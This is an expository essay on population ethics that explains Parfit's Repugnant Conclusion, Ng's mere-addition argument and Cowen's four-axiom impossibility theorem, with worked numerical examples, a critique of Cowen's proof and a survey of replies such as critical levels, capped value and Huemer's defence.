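# Cowen's Argument That Every Population Theory Has Some Repugnant Implication

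## The Repugnant Conclusion and the theory Parfit was looking for

In *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, the economist Tyler Cowen (1996) proved that no ranking of societies can meet four plausible demands at once. He also suspected that every theory of how to rank societies has a repugnant implication in some case. He supported this broader claim with examples that, by his own account, suggest it but don't prove it.

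Cowen's argument belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. A ranking of such outcomes from better to worse is a population axiology. In most everyday moral comparisons, the same people exist in every outcome, and we ask who gains and who loses. That question no longer settles much when who exists varies between outcomes, and the philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) how hard it is to find a better one.

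### A life of muzak and potatoes

Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people, all with very good lives, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Welfare here means how well a life goes for the person living it (Cowen's word is "utility"), and a life with zero welfare is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. If ten billion people have welfare 100 each, their total is a trillion units. A population whose members each have welfare 0.1 has a higher total once it exceeds ten trillion people.

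In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) described two ways a life could sit just above zero, at a level such as 0.1. Its ecstasies might barely make up for its agonies, or it might be painless and drab. He asked his readers to picture the drab kind, in which all that anyone has is "muzak and potatoes" (muzak is the bland piped music of lifts and shops). Cowen adds that this is much worse than a life with a mediocre job and a small house in the suburbs, since each person feels only a very small amount of joy in an entire lifetime.

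It matters that the lives in the crowded world are drab rather than miserable. The economist Partha Dasgupta had described that world as full of the "wretched of the earth". If he were right, one could reject it simply because such lives are not worth living. Cowen points out that this objection is harder to make when the lives are painless.

Parfit accepts that nobody could build this world. Lifting each person to the point where life begins to be worth living takes resources, so filling a planet with people at 0.1 would not produce the greatest possible sum of happiness. He thinks this does not defend a principle that ranks the crowded world higher. He gives the example of someone who believes that only the relief or prevention of suffering matters. On that view, the best outcome would be the painless destruction of all life on Earth. If the person agrees that this would be terrible, they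 can't defend the view by adding that we have no means of doing it, because the view still ranks it first and implies that we should regret our inability. Cowen ignores feasibility for the same reason. He wants to know how welfare compares with other values, and a hypothetical choice shows this as well as a real one. When the economist Peter Hammond tried to block the conclusion by pointing to the costs of large families, Cowen answered that a very large number of small families would produce the same crowded world.

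But Parfit limits this licence to cases we can imagine. The philosopher Robert Nozick had attacked utilitarianism with a "utility monster", a being who gains more from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. Parfit sets this case aside because the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as ours, which we cannot imagine even dimly. We can imagine a muzak-and-potatoes life, and then we only have to imagine a great many such lives.

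### Totals, averages and Theory X

Total utilitarianism, on which the better of two outcomes is the one with the greater sum of welfare, leads most directly to the Repugnant Conclusion. Henry Sidgwick came close to seeing this consequence long before Parfit. He observed that a utilitarian should want population to grow until total happiness, rather than average happiness, is greatest. Parfit's analogy is that the greatest mass of milk might be in a vast heap of bottles with one drop in each.

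Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by welfare per person instead, so it ranks the ten billion at 100 above any number of people at 0.1. But few philosophers accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives two of the standard reasons. The average view ranks a single person above any population of very good lives, however large, if that person's life is slightly better. It also implies that replacing one person whose life is constant torture with millions of tortured people would be an improvement, provided each of them suffers slightly less. Parfit adds that the view could imply it would be best if in future only the best-off nation, say the Norwegians, had children.

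The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Repugnant Conclusion is a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when all else is equal, not just utilitarianism. A theory that also values justice or culture still faces it. As Cowen says, the crowded world may have less of both, but it has a huge amount of welfare, and once each life has some positive value, a large enough population might outweigh those losses.

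Parfit had arrived at the total view through a different puzzle, the Non-Identity Problem. A pregnant woman has an illness that will leave her child with a permanent handicap unless she takes a simple treatment. Another woman has an illness that will handicap any child she conceives now, but if she waits a few months she will have a healthy one. Both seem to have the same sort of reason to act. Yet in the second case the healthy child would be a different child, from a different egg and sperm, so waiting does not make anyone's life go better than it would have otherwise. Parfit thought this difference in identity should not change the verdict. The most straightforward principle that gives this result is to prefer the outcome with the most of whatever makes life worth living. This principle is the total view, which implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

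Parfit called the theory of beneficence he was looking for "Theory X". It had to solve the Non-Identity Problem, avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and deal with a paradox about adding people (the subject of the argument below), without implying anything else morally unacceptable. He concluded that he had not found it.

### Ng's argument from A to B

Five years after Parfit's book, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1989) argued in *What should we do about future generations?* that Theory X does not exist, using only two principles. The first is that mere addition, which means adding people whose lives are worth living without affecting anyone else, makes an outcome better. The second, which he called Non-Antiegalitarianism, is that if two outcomes contain the same people, one with equal welfare for everybody and a higher total is better, other things being equal.

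Ng's own figures run to a billion trillion people, but a smaller case has the same structure.

| Outcome | People | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 people at 100, the other 999,000 at 1 | 1,099,000 | 1.099 |
| B | 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 1,100,000 | 1.1 |

A+ is A with 999,000 extra people, each with a life worth living, and the original thousand are exactly as well off as they were in A. A+ is better than A by the mere addition principle. B has the same million people as A+, with welfare shared equally and a total 1,000 higher, so B is better than A+ by Non-Antiegalitarianism. B is therefore better than A, which means that a population of a million people with welfare just above zero is better than a population of a thousand people with excellent lives.

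The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Suppose A has *n* people at welfare *h*. Add *m* people at a tiny positive welfare *e*, then give everybody a level *f* slightly above *e*. The equal outcome has the higher total whenever *m*(*f* − *e*) is greater than *n*(*h* − *f*). With the numbers in the table, that requires more than 989,000 extra people. Since *m* can be arbitrarily large, *f* can be arbitrarily close to zero, however good the lives in A are.

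A reader who doubts that extra people make the world better can weaken the first principle and say only that A+ is not worse than A. It then follows that B is not worse than A. If A were better than B, it would also be better than A+, since B is better than A+, and that contradicts the weakened principle. Ng regards this result as bad enough to count as an instance of the Repugnant Conclusion. Getting from "not worse" to "at least as good" also requires assuming completeness, the condition that any two outcomes can be ranked against each other.

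Average utilitarianism rejects the argument's first step, the move from A to A+, because the average drops from 100 to 1.099. It accepts the move from A+ to B, which raises the average a little. Rejecting the first step implies that the world would be better if the 999,000 had never existed, although they are glad to be alive and harm nobody. The Overcoming Bias blog post *No Theory X in Shining Armour* includes a harsher case that Ng sent in after reading the post. It starts with 100 million people at welfare 100. Another 100 million then join them at 80, and their arrival raises the first group to 110. Everyone who already existed gains, and the newcomers have good lives, but the average falls from 100 to 95, so the average view opposes the change.

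Inequality is the obvious candidate for a better reason to reject mere addition, since A is perfectly equal and A+ is not. But the inequality in Parfit's version is natural and involves no injustice, and he finds it hard to believe that it justifies the view that the extra people should never have lived. He also argues that we cannot call A+ worse than A simply because it leads to B. That would be rejecting one of several inconsistent beliefs because it is inconsistent with the others, and one could say the same against any of them.

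The post's claim that the second principle is impregnable seems too strong. In the table, the original thousand lose 98.9 units each so that everyone else can gain a tenth of a unit, and someone who thinks tiny benefits to many people should not outweigh enormous losses to a few will reject this. But Parfit has a longer version of the argument that avoids such a severe trade-off. In one kind of step, he adds a very large number of people with worthwhile lives and makes everyone who already existed better off. In the other, the best-off group loses a little while an equally large, worse-off group gains much more. He repeats this pair of steps until everybody's life is barely worth living, so the argument reaches the same conclusion through steps that are each hard to reject.

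Ng and Parfit responded to the argument in opposite ways. Ng accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and recommends the total view for impartial comparisons, while allowing that people may be partial where their own interests are at stake. He attributes the feeling of repugnance to partiality or to a poor grasp of large numbers. Most people, he says, prefer a billion people at welfare 200 both to a single being at 100 billion and to a billion billion people at 0.001, and he thinks they do so because the first world looks like ours. If the billion people are better than the single being because their total welfare is higher, then by the same reasoning the billion billion people should be better still. This argument will persuade someone who prefers the billion people for their total welfare, but someone who prefers them for another reason, such as the variety of lives and relationships among them,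 need not accept it.

Parfit wanted to reject the Repugnant Conclusion, and in 1986 he sketched a way to do so that appeals to the best things in life: the finest art, creative work and personal relationships. A world declining to muzak and potatoes might first lose Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice. Parfit suggested that a change may be for the worse if it destroys one of these, even when it brings a great net benefit to the people affected. He called this position Perfectionism and admitted that it seemed to him "at times, crazy". One difficulty is that quality declines gradually. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other music is nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak, so it is hard to say why no amount of the next best thing could make up for losing the best.

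### Social welfare functions and Arrow's theorem

Cowen adopts the idea that more than one thing makes a society good, and he states it in the language of economics. A social welfare function is a rule that scores each possible society and ranks societies by their scores, which might depend on total welfare together with, say, culture and dignity. Theory X, in Cowen's reading, would be such a function. The best-known result about rules of this general kind comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who asked how to combine many individuals' rankings into one ranking for society. Majority voting can fail to do this because it can produce a cycle. If one voter ranks three options *x*, *y*, *z*, a second *y*, *z*, *x*, and a third *z*, *x*, *y*, then majorities prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can always yield a complete and consistent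 ranking, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options solely by how individuals rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator whose preferences always prevail. A proof that no ranking or rule can meet every condition on a given list is called an impossibility theorem. Economists commonly escape Arrow's theorem by letting the rule depend on how strongly people prefer things. Cowen's four axioms are meant to show that a similar problem then returns, with a single value in the dictator's place.

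### Living every life in turn

Seven years before that paper, in *Normative population theory*, Cowen (1989) tried to say which population is best. He rejected both utilitarian answers and contractarian ones, which rest on what people would agree to under fair conditions, because each has unacceptable implications. He proposed instead that the best population is the one you would prefer if you had to live every life in it, one after another.

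This turns a question about many people into a question about one very long existence. The number of people carries some weight, because each additional person gives the chooser more life to live. Someone who expected to live just one of the lives, picked at random, would have reason to care only about the average. But the chooser does not have to maximise total welfare. A person may prefer a shorter, more intense life to an immensely long one with more total welfare, a puzzle Cowen calls Methuselah's Paradox. Someone with that preference could choose ten billion excellent lives in a row over trillions of dreary ones, and the Repugnant Conclusion would not follow.

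De la Croix and Doepke (2021) use a related device in *A Soul's View of the Optimal Population Problem*. They imagine a fixed number of souls who are reincarnated repeatedly, so a smaller population means a longer wait for the next life. They use reincarnation only as a metaphor, to replace the question of what non-existence is worth with the easier question of how bad it is to wait. Cowen's chooser doesn't wait between lives, and a larger population only gives the chooser more life to live through.

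The 1989 proposal's main weakness is that it depends so heavily on the chooser's preference. Ng replied in the same year that we should accept the very long life of small pleasures, and a chooser who agreed with him would pick the crowded world. Cowen later stopped treating the single life as a secure basis for the argument. In his 1996 paper he counted Methuselah's choice, which had once helped him avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, along with that conclusion among the puzzles a theory of value has to face.

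## Cowen's four axioms and why they conflict

In his 1996 paper, Cowen treats the Repugnant Conclusion as a problem about weighing values. A theory that ranks the crowded world must specify how far one value can make up for a lack of the others. Cowen's four axioms restrict how it can do so, and he offers them as starting points for discussion rather than as a moral theory.

### The four axioms

Axiom 1, universal domain, is that we can rank all outcomes. Cowen concedes that few people accept this as literally true. He includes it because a theorist could otherwise avoid an unpleasant conclusion by declaring the societies involved incomparable. He thinks a theorist who does this with every hard case has given up looking for a population theory.

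Cowen takes the name "universal domain" from Arrow but uses it for a different condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow's condition requires a rule to give a result for every possible combination of individual preferences. If ties are allowed, there are 13 ways to rank three options, so three people can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations. A separate condition, social ordering, requires the result to rank every pair of options (completeness) and to be transitive, meaning that whenever *x* ranks level with or above *y*, and *y* ranks level with or above *z*, *x* also ranks level with or above *z*. Cowen's universal domain is the completeness part of social ordering. He does not list transitivity, although he relies on it when he gives each society a numerical score.

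Under Axiom 2, the value of total utility, a society with more total utility is better in at least one respect, though it may still be worse overall. This axiom limits the theorem to theories for which the Repugnant Conclusion is a problem, since a theory that gives welfare no weight gives no reason to favour the crowded world.

Axiom 3, value pluralism, is a demanding version of the idea that more than one value should matter. Cowen asks us to imagine dividing all the values except one between two societies, as unevenly as we like. If some division of the remaining value could always make the society with more of it better, that value could outweigh everything else, and value pluralism forbids this. It therefore rules out any strict hierarchy in which one value always comes first and the others only break ties. It still allows utility to decide between two societies that both have plenty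 of culture and justice.

Cowen justifies this axiom by saying that it expresses what people find repugnant about the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who cared only about total utility would not object to that conclusion. Several readers told him that the conflict could also arise within a single value, because a person who cares only about welfare may be torn between its total and its average. He replied that this was a difference in labels, and that he counts total and average utility as two values.

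Axiom 4, nonvanishing value, is that a very large addition to a value should never make a negligible difference, however much of that value there already is. In Cowen's more exact version, whatever the levels of the other values, some sufficiently large quantity of the value must be preferable to "an increment of some other value or values". He doesn't specify how large this increment may be, though much depends on its size. He defends the axiom as a complement to value pluralism, since a value should not become infinitely unimportant any more than it should become infinitely important. He applies it only to total utility.

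To see why the axioms might conflict, suppose society A is better than society B because it has more culture and dignity, and B's utility then keeps growing. Either the added utility eventually outweighs A's advantages, which violates value pluralism as Cowen interprets it, or further increases eventually add almost nothing to B's value, which violates nonvanishing value.

### The proof in the appendix

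Cowen sketches a mathematical version in an appendix, where the roles are reversed and A is the society with much less culture and dignity. Universal domain requires a ranking of A and B, and the value of total utility allows their welfare to count towards the ranking. Cowen holds A's culture and dignity fixed and raises its total utility step by step, which gives a sequence of social welfare scores for A.

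Value pluralism requires an upper limit on A's score in the sequence. If the score could rise without limit, it would eventually pass B's, however much culture and dignity B had, and we would have to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Under nonvanishing value, adding a great deal of utility must always improve A, so its score rises at every step. The axiom covers only very large additions, but we can make each step as large as we like.

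A rising sequence that stays below a ceiling converges to a limit. For any positive number, however small, there is a point after which every score falls short of the limit by less than that number. From then on, no amount of extra utility can raise the score by that much. Cowen concludes that utility has become negligible, which violates nonvanishing value.

For example, a scoring rule could give a society 100*U*/(*U* + 1,000) points for its total utility *U*, plus separate points for its culture.

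| Total utility | Points from utility | Gain from the next 1,000 units | Room left below 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 16.7 | 50 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 99,000 | 99 | 0.01 | 1 |

A society with a utility of 1,000 and 60 points of culture scores 110. A society without culture scores less than 100 whatever its utility, so even the most crowded world scores lower. But the same limit causes a problem in societies that already have a lot of utility. At a utility of 9,000, a society has 90 points from utility and can gain less than 10 more, so no further utility can make up for losing 10 points of culture. At a utility of 99,000, the same is true of losing a single point.

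Value pluralism applies to every value, so culture needs a limit too. Otherwise, enough culture could outweigh anything. We can add dignity as a third value and let culture and dignity contribute at most 100 points each. Then no value on its own can outweigh a large enough shortfall in the other two.

### A test of the proof

The proof relies on the inference that utility matters less and less because the score rises less and less. A test that goes beyond Cowen's paper shows that this inference fails. Suppose we replace each score *S* in a ranking with positive scores by *S*/(1 + *S*), so that 9 becomes 0.9, 99 becomes 0.99, and 999 becomes 0.999. Higher scores remain higher, so the ranking of societies does not change, but every score is now below 1.

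We can apply this replacement to a rule that adds utility and culture points together with no limit on either. Under this rule, 11 extra units of utility make up for losing 10 points of culture, however much utility there already is, so utility never becomes negligible. After the replacement, the score still rises with utility but stays below 1, so the gains shrink towards zero. Going from an original score of 999 to 1,009 adds only about 0.00001. By Cowen's reasoning, the rule should now violate nonvanishing value. But 11 units of utility still make up for 10 points of culture, because the replacement also shrinks the drop in score from losing culture. So we can't infer anything about trade-offs from convergence alone. A ceiling isn't enough for value pluralism either, since enough utility still outweighs any loss of culture under this rule.

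Value pluralism implies a ceiling whatever scale is used, because if no amount of utility can lift A above B, A's score can never exceed B's. Jensen (2007), in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion*, proves more generally that if enough of one good is better than any amount of another, the scores for growing amounts of the other good have an upper bound. His scores represent only the order of the outcomes, and he concludes that such a bound does not show that the two goods differ radically in value.

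Finite scores also exist for any complete and transitive ranking with a countable number of levels (levels that one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on), by a standard theorem that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) cite in *Value Superiority*. The scores exist even when some goods in the ranking are better than any amount of certain others.

Cowen could reply that his scores measure more than the order of outcomes. If a society's score is the sum of contributions from utility, culture and dignity, as in the example with the table, then losing 10 points of culture lowers the score by the same amount at every level of utility. Shrinking gains from utility then do mean that utility eventually cannot make up for that loss. But this reply depends on the assumption that the contributions add up, which is not part of any of the four axioms. Cowen himself describes a social welfare function as a formula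 for ranking outcomes.

### The axioms as trade-offs

We can avoid the difficulty by asking which losses extra utility can make up for, without using scores. Under value pluralism, at least one society could suffer a loss in values other than utility that no amount of extra utility would make up for. The implications of nonvanishing value depend on the size of the "increment" in Cowen's definition.

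If the increment can be any size, nonvanishing value means that enough utility can make up for any loss in other values, in any society. This directly contradicts value pluralism, without any need for completeness or transitivity. But the contradiction adds little, because anyone who accepts value pluralism has already rejected nonvanishing value in this sense. Cowen probably meant something weaker. He says a limit on utility violates the axiom because large gains in utility then fail to outweigh "very small declines" in other values.

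Suppose enough utility can always make up for losing up to one point of culture. A society with 60 points of culture could then lose one point and gain enough utility to be better than it was before. After 60 such steps there is no culture left, and each society in the chain is better than the one before it. If "better than" is transitive, the last society is better than the first, so utility has made up for the loss of all 60 points. The same method works for any other amount of culture, and for dignity, if a finite number of small steps covers the whole loss. Enough utility can then make up for any loss, which contradicts value pluralism.

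This argument depends on the steps having a fixed minimum size. Suppose we know only that in every society, more utility can compensate for some loss of culture, perhaps a very small one. Starting from 60 points, the steps might be 25 points, 12.5, 6.25 and so on. They never total more than 50 points, so culture never falls below 10. The rule in the table permits this kind of chain, starting from a utility of 1,000. It always leaves some room below 100 points, so more utility can always make up for a small enough loss. The rule therefore satisfies both value pluralism and this very weak form of nonvanishing value.

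The same gap has come up in a debate about pain. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argued that "better than" is not transitive, using a chain that begins with a year of excruciating agony. Each later experience is slightly less intense but lasts much longer, and seems worse than the one before. The chain ends with a mild pain that lasts immensely long but seems better than the year of agony. Binmore and Voorhoeve (2003), in *Defending transitivity against zeno's paradox*, replied that the argument is a version of Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles has to catch a tortoise in infinitely many, ever smaller stages. If the reductions in intensity keep getting smaller, the chain may never reach mild pain.

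Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, answered that Rachels and Temkin can easily repair this by assuming that one fixed reduction in intensity works at every point in the chain. He finds that just as plausible as assuming that some reduction works at each point. He also doubts that people can distinguish infinitely many intensities of pain.

Carlson's first answer is less persuasive when applied to Cowen's axioms. Someone who thinks the value of utility has a limit will expect extra utility to make up for smaller and smaller losses as that value nears the limit, and so has a reason to reject a fixed step. Carlson's point about finitely many levels is harder to reject. If only finitely many differences in culture matter morally, there is a smallest loss, and the chain reaches the bottom after a finite number of steps. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's impossibility theorems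 also need such a chain. According to Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, they assume that a finite sequence of slight differences connects any two welfare levels.

The chain argument also works in reverse. Anyone who accepts value pluralism, transitivity and the 60 steps must also accept that, at some step, no amount of utility makes up for losing a single point of culture. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a similar result for any finite chain of goods under a complete and transitive ranking. If enough of the first good is better than any amount of the last, then enough of some good in the chain is better than any amount of the next.

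Such a break can be easy to miss. In their example, single units of three goods are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further unit of a good adds half as much as the one before. One unit of the first good is better than any number of units of the third, whose total value stays below 4. But enough of the second good is worth more than 5, and enough of the third is worth more than 3, so no single unit is better than every amount of the next good. The break appears only with larger quantities. Two units of the second good are worth 4.5, which is more than any amount of the third.

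Cowen's theorem therefore survives with different assumptions from those he lists. Suppose that enough utility always makes up for a loss of some fixed small size in other values, and that a finite number of these losses adds up to a large one. If the ranking of societies is transitive, enough utility must then make up for the large loss too. Completeness matters only if we weaken nonvanishing value to the claim that, after a small loss, enough utility makes a society *not worse* than before. We then need completeness to infer that the society is at least as good as before, so that we can link the steps together. The axiom that total utility has value is redundant, since utility that can make up for losses already matters. The result is still awkward for anyone who thinks that enough utility could always make up for losing a little culture but that no amount could replace culture entirely.

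### From one dictator to another

Cowen ends by comparing his result with Arrow's theorem, and in particular with Arrow's dictator. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so his rules use only the order in which each person ranks the options, without information about whose preference is stronger. Cowen argues that if two people disagree about *x* and *y*, and we cannot compare how much the outcome matters to each of them, we can resolve the disagreement only by letting one of them have their way. He explains Arrow's general result as an extension of this two-person case.

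Comparing strengths of preference removes this kind of dictatorship. If moving from *x* to *y* lowers one person's welfare by 2 units and raises the other's by 10, a rule that adds up welfare ranks *y* higher. If the loss were 10 and the gain 2, it would rank *x* higher, so neither person always prevails. Arrow's theorem does not apply to this rule because the rule does not meet his requirement that the ranking of two options depend only on how individuals order them.

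But adding up welfare also makes total utility a quantity that can grow without limit. Cowen warns that once we can weigh values on a common scale, one of them may "swamp all others in importance". He calls this "value dictatorship", and in the Repugnant Conclusion the dominant value is total utility. He thinks the danger remains however much information we have about people's welfare. Arrhenius (1999) makes a similar observation about a theorem with different conditions in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*. He notes that comparing welfare between people, the standard remedy for Arrow's result, leads to another impossibility.

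Cowen's dictator is weaker than Arrow's, though. Arrow's dictator gets his way whenever he strictly prefers one option to another, so other people's preferences can matter only where he is indifferent. A value would have that much power only if it came first in a strict hierarchy. In the Repugnant Conclusion, a small gain in total utility need not outweigh a great loss of culture, but a large enough gain always does.

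## Which axiom could be given up

Anyone who wants a theory that ranks populations has to reject at least one of the four axioms. Cowen considers each and finds nonvanishing value the easiest to doubt, but he doesn't think dropping it solves the problem.

### Leaving some outcomes unranked

Someone could refuse to rank the crowded world against the smaller, happier one. Cowen calls this "a surrender, not a solution". He argues that we find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant only because we have already compared the two worlds and judged the crowded one worse.

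Parfit later found a way to give up completeness that avoids this reply. Arrhenius recounts in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that Parfit came to think some things are only "imprecisely equally" good. His example was the genius of Einstein and Bach. Neither man seems the greater genius, but they can't be exactly equal either, because then, as Nebel (2015) explains in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, a Bach who had also finished *The Art of Fugue* would have been a greater genius than Einstein.

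Imprecise equality is not transitive. In a chain of worlds that runs from excellent lives down to muzak and potatoes, each world can be imprecisely equal to the one before, even though the last is much worse than the first. Parfit can therefore say that the last world is worse. He gives up only smaller comparisons, such as the claim that a world where everyone is at 99 is better than one where some are at 101 and the rest at 95. Giving these up also weakens nonvanishing value to its "not worse" version. That version conflicts with value pluralism only if completeness holds, and Parfit gives up completeness, so the contradiction disappears.

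Parfit first attributed the imprecision to differences in population size. A similar idea is that adding a life within some range of welfare makes a world neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good as before. Nebel endorses John Broome's objection that this is ad hoc. Sartre's student, who must choose between fighting in the war and caring for his mother, faces a conflict between honour and love, whereas a world with more people has more of the same value. But this objection has little force when a society gives up culture and dignity for welfare, since those seem to be different values. Incomparability is therefore more plausible in Cowen's setting than in theories that count only welfare, and he dismisses it too quickly.

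Parfit eventually appealed to conflicts between values too, particularly between the quality of the best things in life and the quantity of welfare. Arrhenius replies with what Parfit called "Roller-Coaster" lives, which contain all the best things in life but so much suffering that they are barely worth living. A crowded world of such lives has lost none of the best things, so it is hard to see which values conflict. And if enough roller-coaster lives would be better than the original world, the same number of drab lives would be better too, provided each went slightly better for the person living it. Parfit mentioned the roller-coaster case but chose not to discuss the questions it raises.

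### Not counting all utility

Purely rights-based theories, such as Kant's and Nozick's, give welfare no weight. Cowen sets them aside because he wants to know what follows from theories that give it some weight.

The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed a less drastic change, a "critical level" that a person's welfare must exceed before their existence improves the world. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) sets out the simplest version, in which each person contributes their welfare minus the critical level. If the level is 5, adding lives at 1 makes the world worse, however many are added. Cowen objects that no level is satisfactory, because with a low one a vast population just above it produces another Repugnant Conclusion, and with a high one we fail to count lives that are valuable.

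Arrhenius shows that critical levels also imply what he calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with lives not worth living than people with lives worth living. With a critical level of 5, adding a hundred people at welfare 1 subtracts 400 points, while adding ten people at −10 subtracts only 150. A larger population can also score lower than a smaller one even when everyone in it is better off than anyone in the smaller one. Ten people at 1 score −40, while a hundred people at 2 score −300.

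### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Ng rejects value pluralism because he thinks only welfare matters. Cowen says that having to accept this would be "dramatic ethical news". Few people have followed Ng.

The philosopher Michael Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. His main argument, in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), compares three worlds. World A has a million people at welfare 100. In A+ the same million are at 101, and another 99 million people exist at 1. In Z all 100 million are at 3. Huemer argues that A+ is better than A because everyone who would exist in either world has a self-interested reason to prefer it. His second step is the same as Ng's. Everyone in Z has equal welfare and the total is higher than in A+, so Z is better than A+ and therefore better than A.

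Unlike in Ng's version of the argument, the original people here gain from the newcomers' arrival, so even someone who ignores the interests of people who might never exist has a reason to favour A+. The move to Z can still be doubted on the same grounds as Ng's second step, since the welfare of a million people drops from 101 to 3.

Huemer also thinks we should distrust our sense of repugnance, because people are bad at adding up small quantities. His example is a huge sheet of paper, a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times. He expects most people to guess that the result would be less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick.

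His argument weakens value pluralism less than it might seem to. He compares worlds only "with respect to utility", and assumes that they are alike in justice, freedom and knowledge. A reader could accept that Z is better than A in this respect and still deny that any amount of welfare could make up for losing all culture. To reject Cowen's axiom, one must also claim either that only welfare matters or that enough welfare outweighs everything else.

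### Capping the value of utility

Cowen considers nonvanishing value less compelling than value pluralism. Without value pluralism, a single value can make all the others irrelevant, whereas without nonvanishing value, only one value becomes irrelevant, and only when there is already a great deal of it.

The usual way to reject the axiom is to cap the value of utility. On Larry Temkin's version, total utility can add only a limited amount to a society's value, so once the total is high, no further increase can make up for losing even a little of certain other goods. Thomas Hurka suggested instead that the value of an extra life depends on how many people there are. The number of people matters a lot in small populations, while average welfare matters more in large ones.

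One drawback of a cap is that discovering a distant population would change the value of lives here. Under the earlier scoring rule, which limits the points from utility to 100, raising utility from 1,000 to 2,000 adds 16.7 points, which outweighs the loss of 10 points of culture. If astronomers then discovered a remote civilisation with a utility of 98,000, the same 1,000-unit increase would add only about 0.01 of a point. The exchange would no longer be worth making, even though nothing on Earth had changed.

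Cowen's examples are a census that missed many people and the discovery of intelligent extraterrestrials. He allows that some revaluation may be defensible if we judge a society as a whole. But under a cap, a large group of people with low welfare could lose almost all of its value. Huemer repeats Parfit's similar objection about the past, that our reasons to have children shouldn't depend on research into how many ancient Egyptians there were and how happy they were.

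Ng put Hurka's idea into a formula, which he called Theory X′, although he prefers the total view. The formula multiplies average welfare by a weight that rises more and more slowly with population. The first person adds 1 to the weight, the second adds *k*, the third *k*², and so on, where *k* is between 0 and 1. If *k* is 0.9, the weight never reaches 10. A population with average welfare of 0.1 then scores less than 1, however large it is, while ten billion people with average welfare of 100 score about 1,000.

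Theory X′ avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Arrhenius gives an example with *k* = 0.9, starting from one person at welfare 100.

| Population | Weight | Average welfare | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| The same person and two people at +1 | 2.71 | 34 | about 92 |
| The same person and one person at −1 | 1.9 | 49.5 | about 94 |

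Both additions lower the score, but adding two people whose lives are worth living lowers it more than adding one person whose life is not. Adding the two happy people lowers the average more, and the extra weight they bring is too small to offset this.

Ng proposes a *k* close to 1, so that the weight levels off only in very large populations. Arrhenius replies that, for any *k*, the same problem returns in a large enough population. A *k* close to 1 also makes the theory behave more like the total view. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson tuned two theories of this kind so that adding one excellent present-day life to a history with a trillion even happier future people would not make things worse. Both theories then prefer a large enough population with 1% as much welfare per person over ten billion very well-off people. The size needed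 is 1.30 trillion on one theory and 1.13 trillion on the other, compared with 1 trillion on the total view. A limit on how much any one person's welfare can count would block this result.

The philosopher Theodore Sider constructed a capped theory that avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. Among people with lives worth living, it counts the best-off person's welfare in full, multiplies the next person's by *k*, the next by *k*², and so on. But the theory favours the best off. With *k* = 0.9, two people at 100 score 190, while one person at 110 and another at 89 score 190.1, even though they have less total welfare and share it unequally. For this reason, Sider did not endorse the theory.

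We can also get a cap indirectly if huge numbers of people with low welfare reduce some other value, such as dignity. Each new life still adds its welfare, but it takes away almost as much dignity, so its net contribution shrinks towards zero. Cowen finds this relatively promising but rejects it because it requires people who harm nobody, and whose lives are worth living, to have negative dignity once there are enough of them. He also thinks it misdescribes what bothers us about the crowded world. We think that muzak-and-potatoes lives don't add up to much in the first place, rather than that they add up to an enormous benefit which some even greater disgrace cancels out.

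### Four cases without extra people

Cowen's main argument against relying on a cap on the value of added lives is that the same problem arises elsewhere. He describes four cases in which small amounts of welfare add up to an overwhelming total even though no people are added.

Methuselah's Paradox, familiar from Cowen's 1989 paper, sets 200 ecstatic years against a single, immensely long life of muzak and potatoes.

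The Conundrum of the Cure concerns a very large number of people, all of the same age, about to die of a disease. Dialysis would give all of them another thirty years, but the machines are so expensive that life would be barely worth living. A cure would give thirty healthy, happy years to two billion people, and most of the others would die almost at once. If the population is large enough, dialysis produces more welfare. All these people already exist, so giving less weight to people not yet born makes no difference.

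In the Paradox of the Chairs, a very large population is already happy, and nobody's welfare is near zero. A windfall could either make twenty million of these people fantastically happy or make everyone's chair slightly more comfortable. If the population is large enough, improving the chairs adds more to total welfare.

Prometheus's Paradox applies the same reasoning to suffering. Prometheus is chained to a rock and faces two hundred million years of torture. In a world with enough people, making every chair slightly less comfortable would cause more total suffering. If we can prevent only one of these harms, adding up welfare implies that we should prevent the discomfort rather than the torture.

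These cases show that a cap on added lives is not enough. Temkin's cap on the value of all utility doesn't solve the case of the chairs either, because if two outcomes differ only in welfare, the one with the higher total still scores higher, even if only slightly. To avoid this result, a theory must limit how far tiny benefits to many people can outweigh a great benefit to a few.

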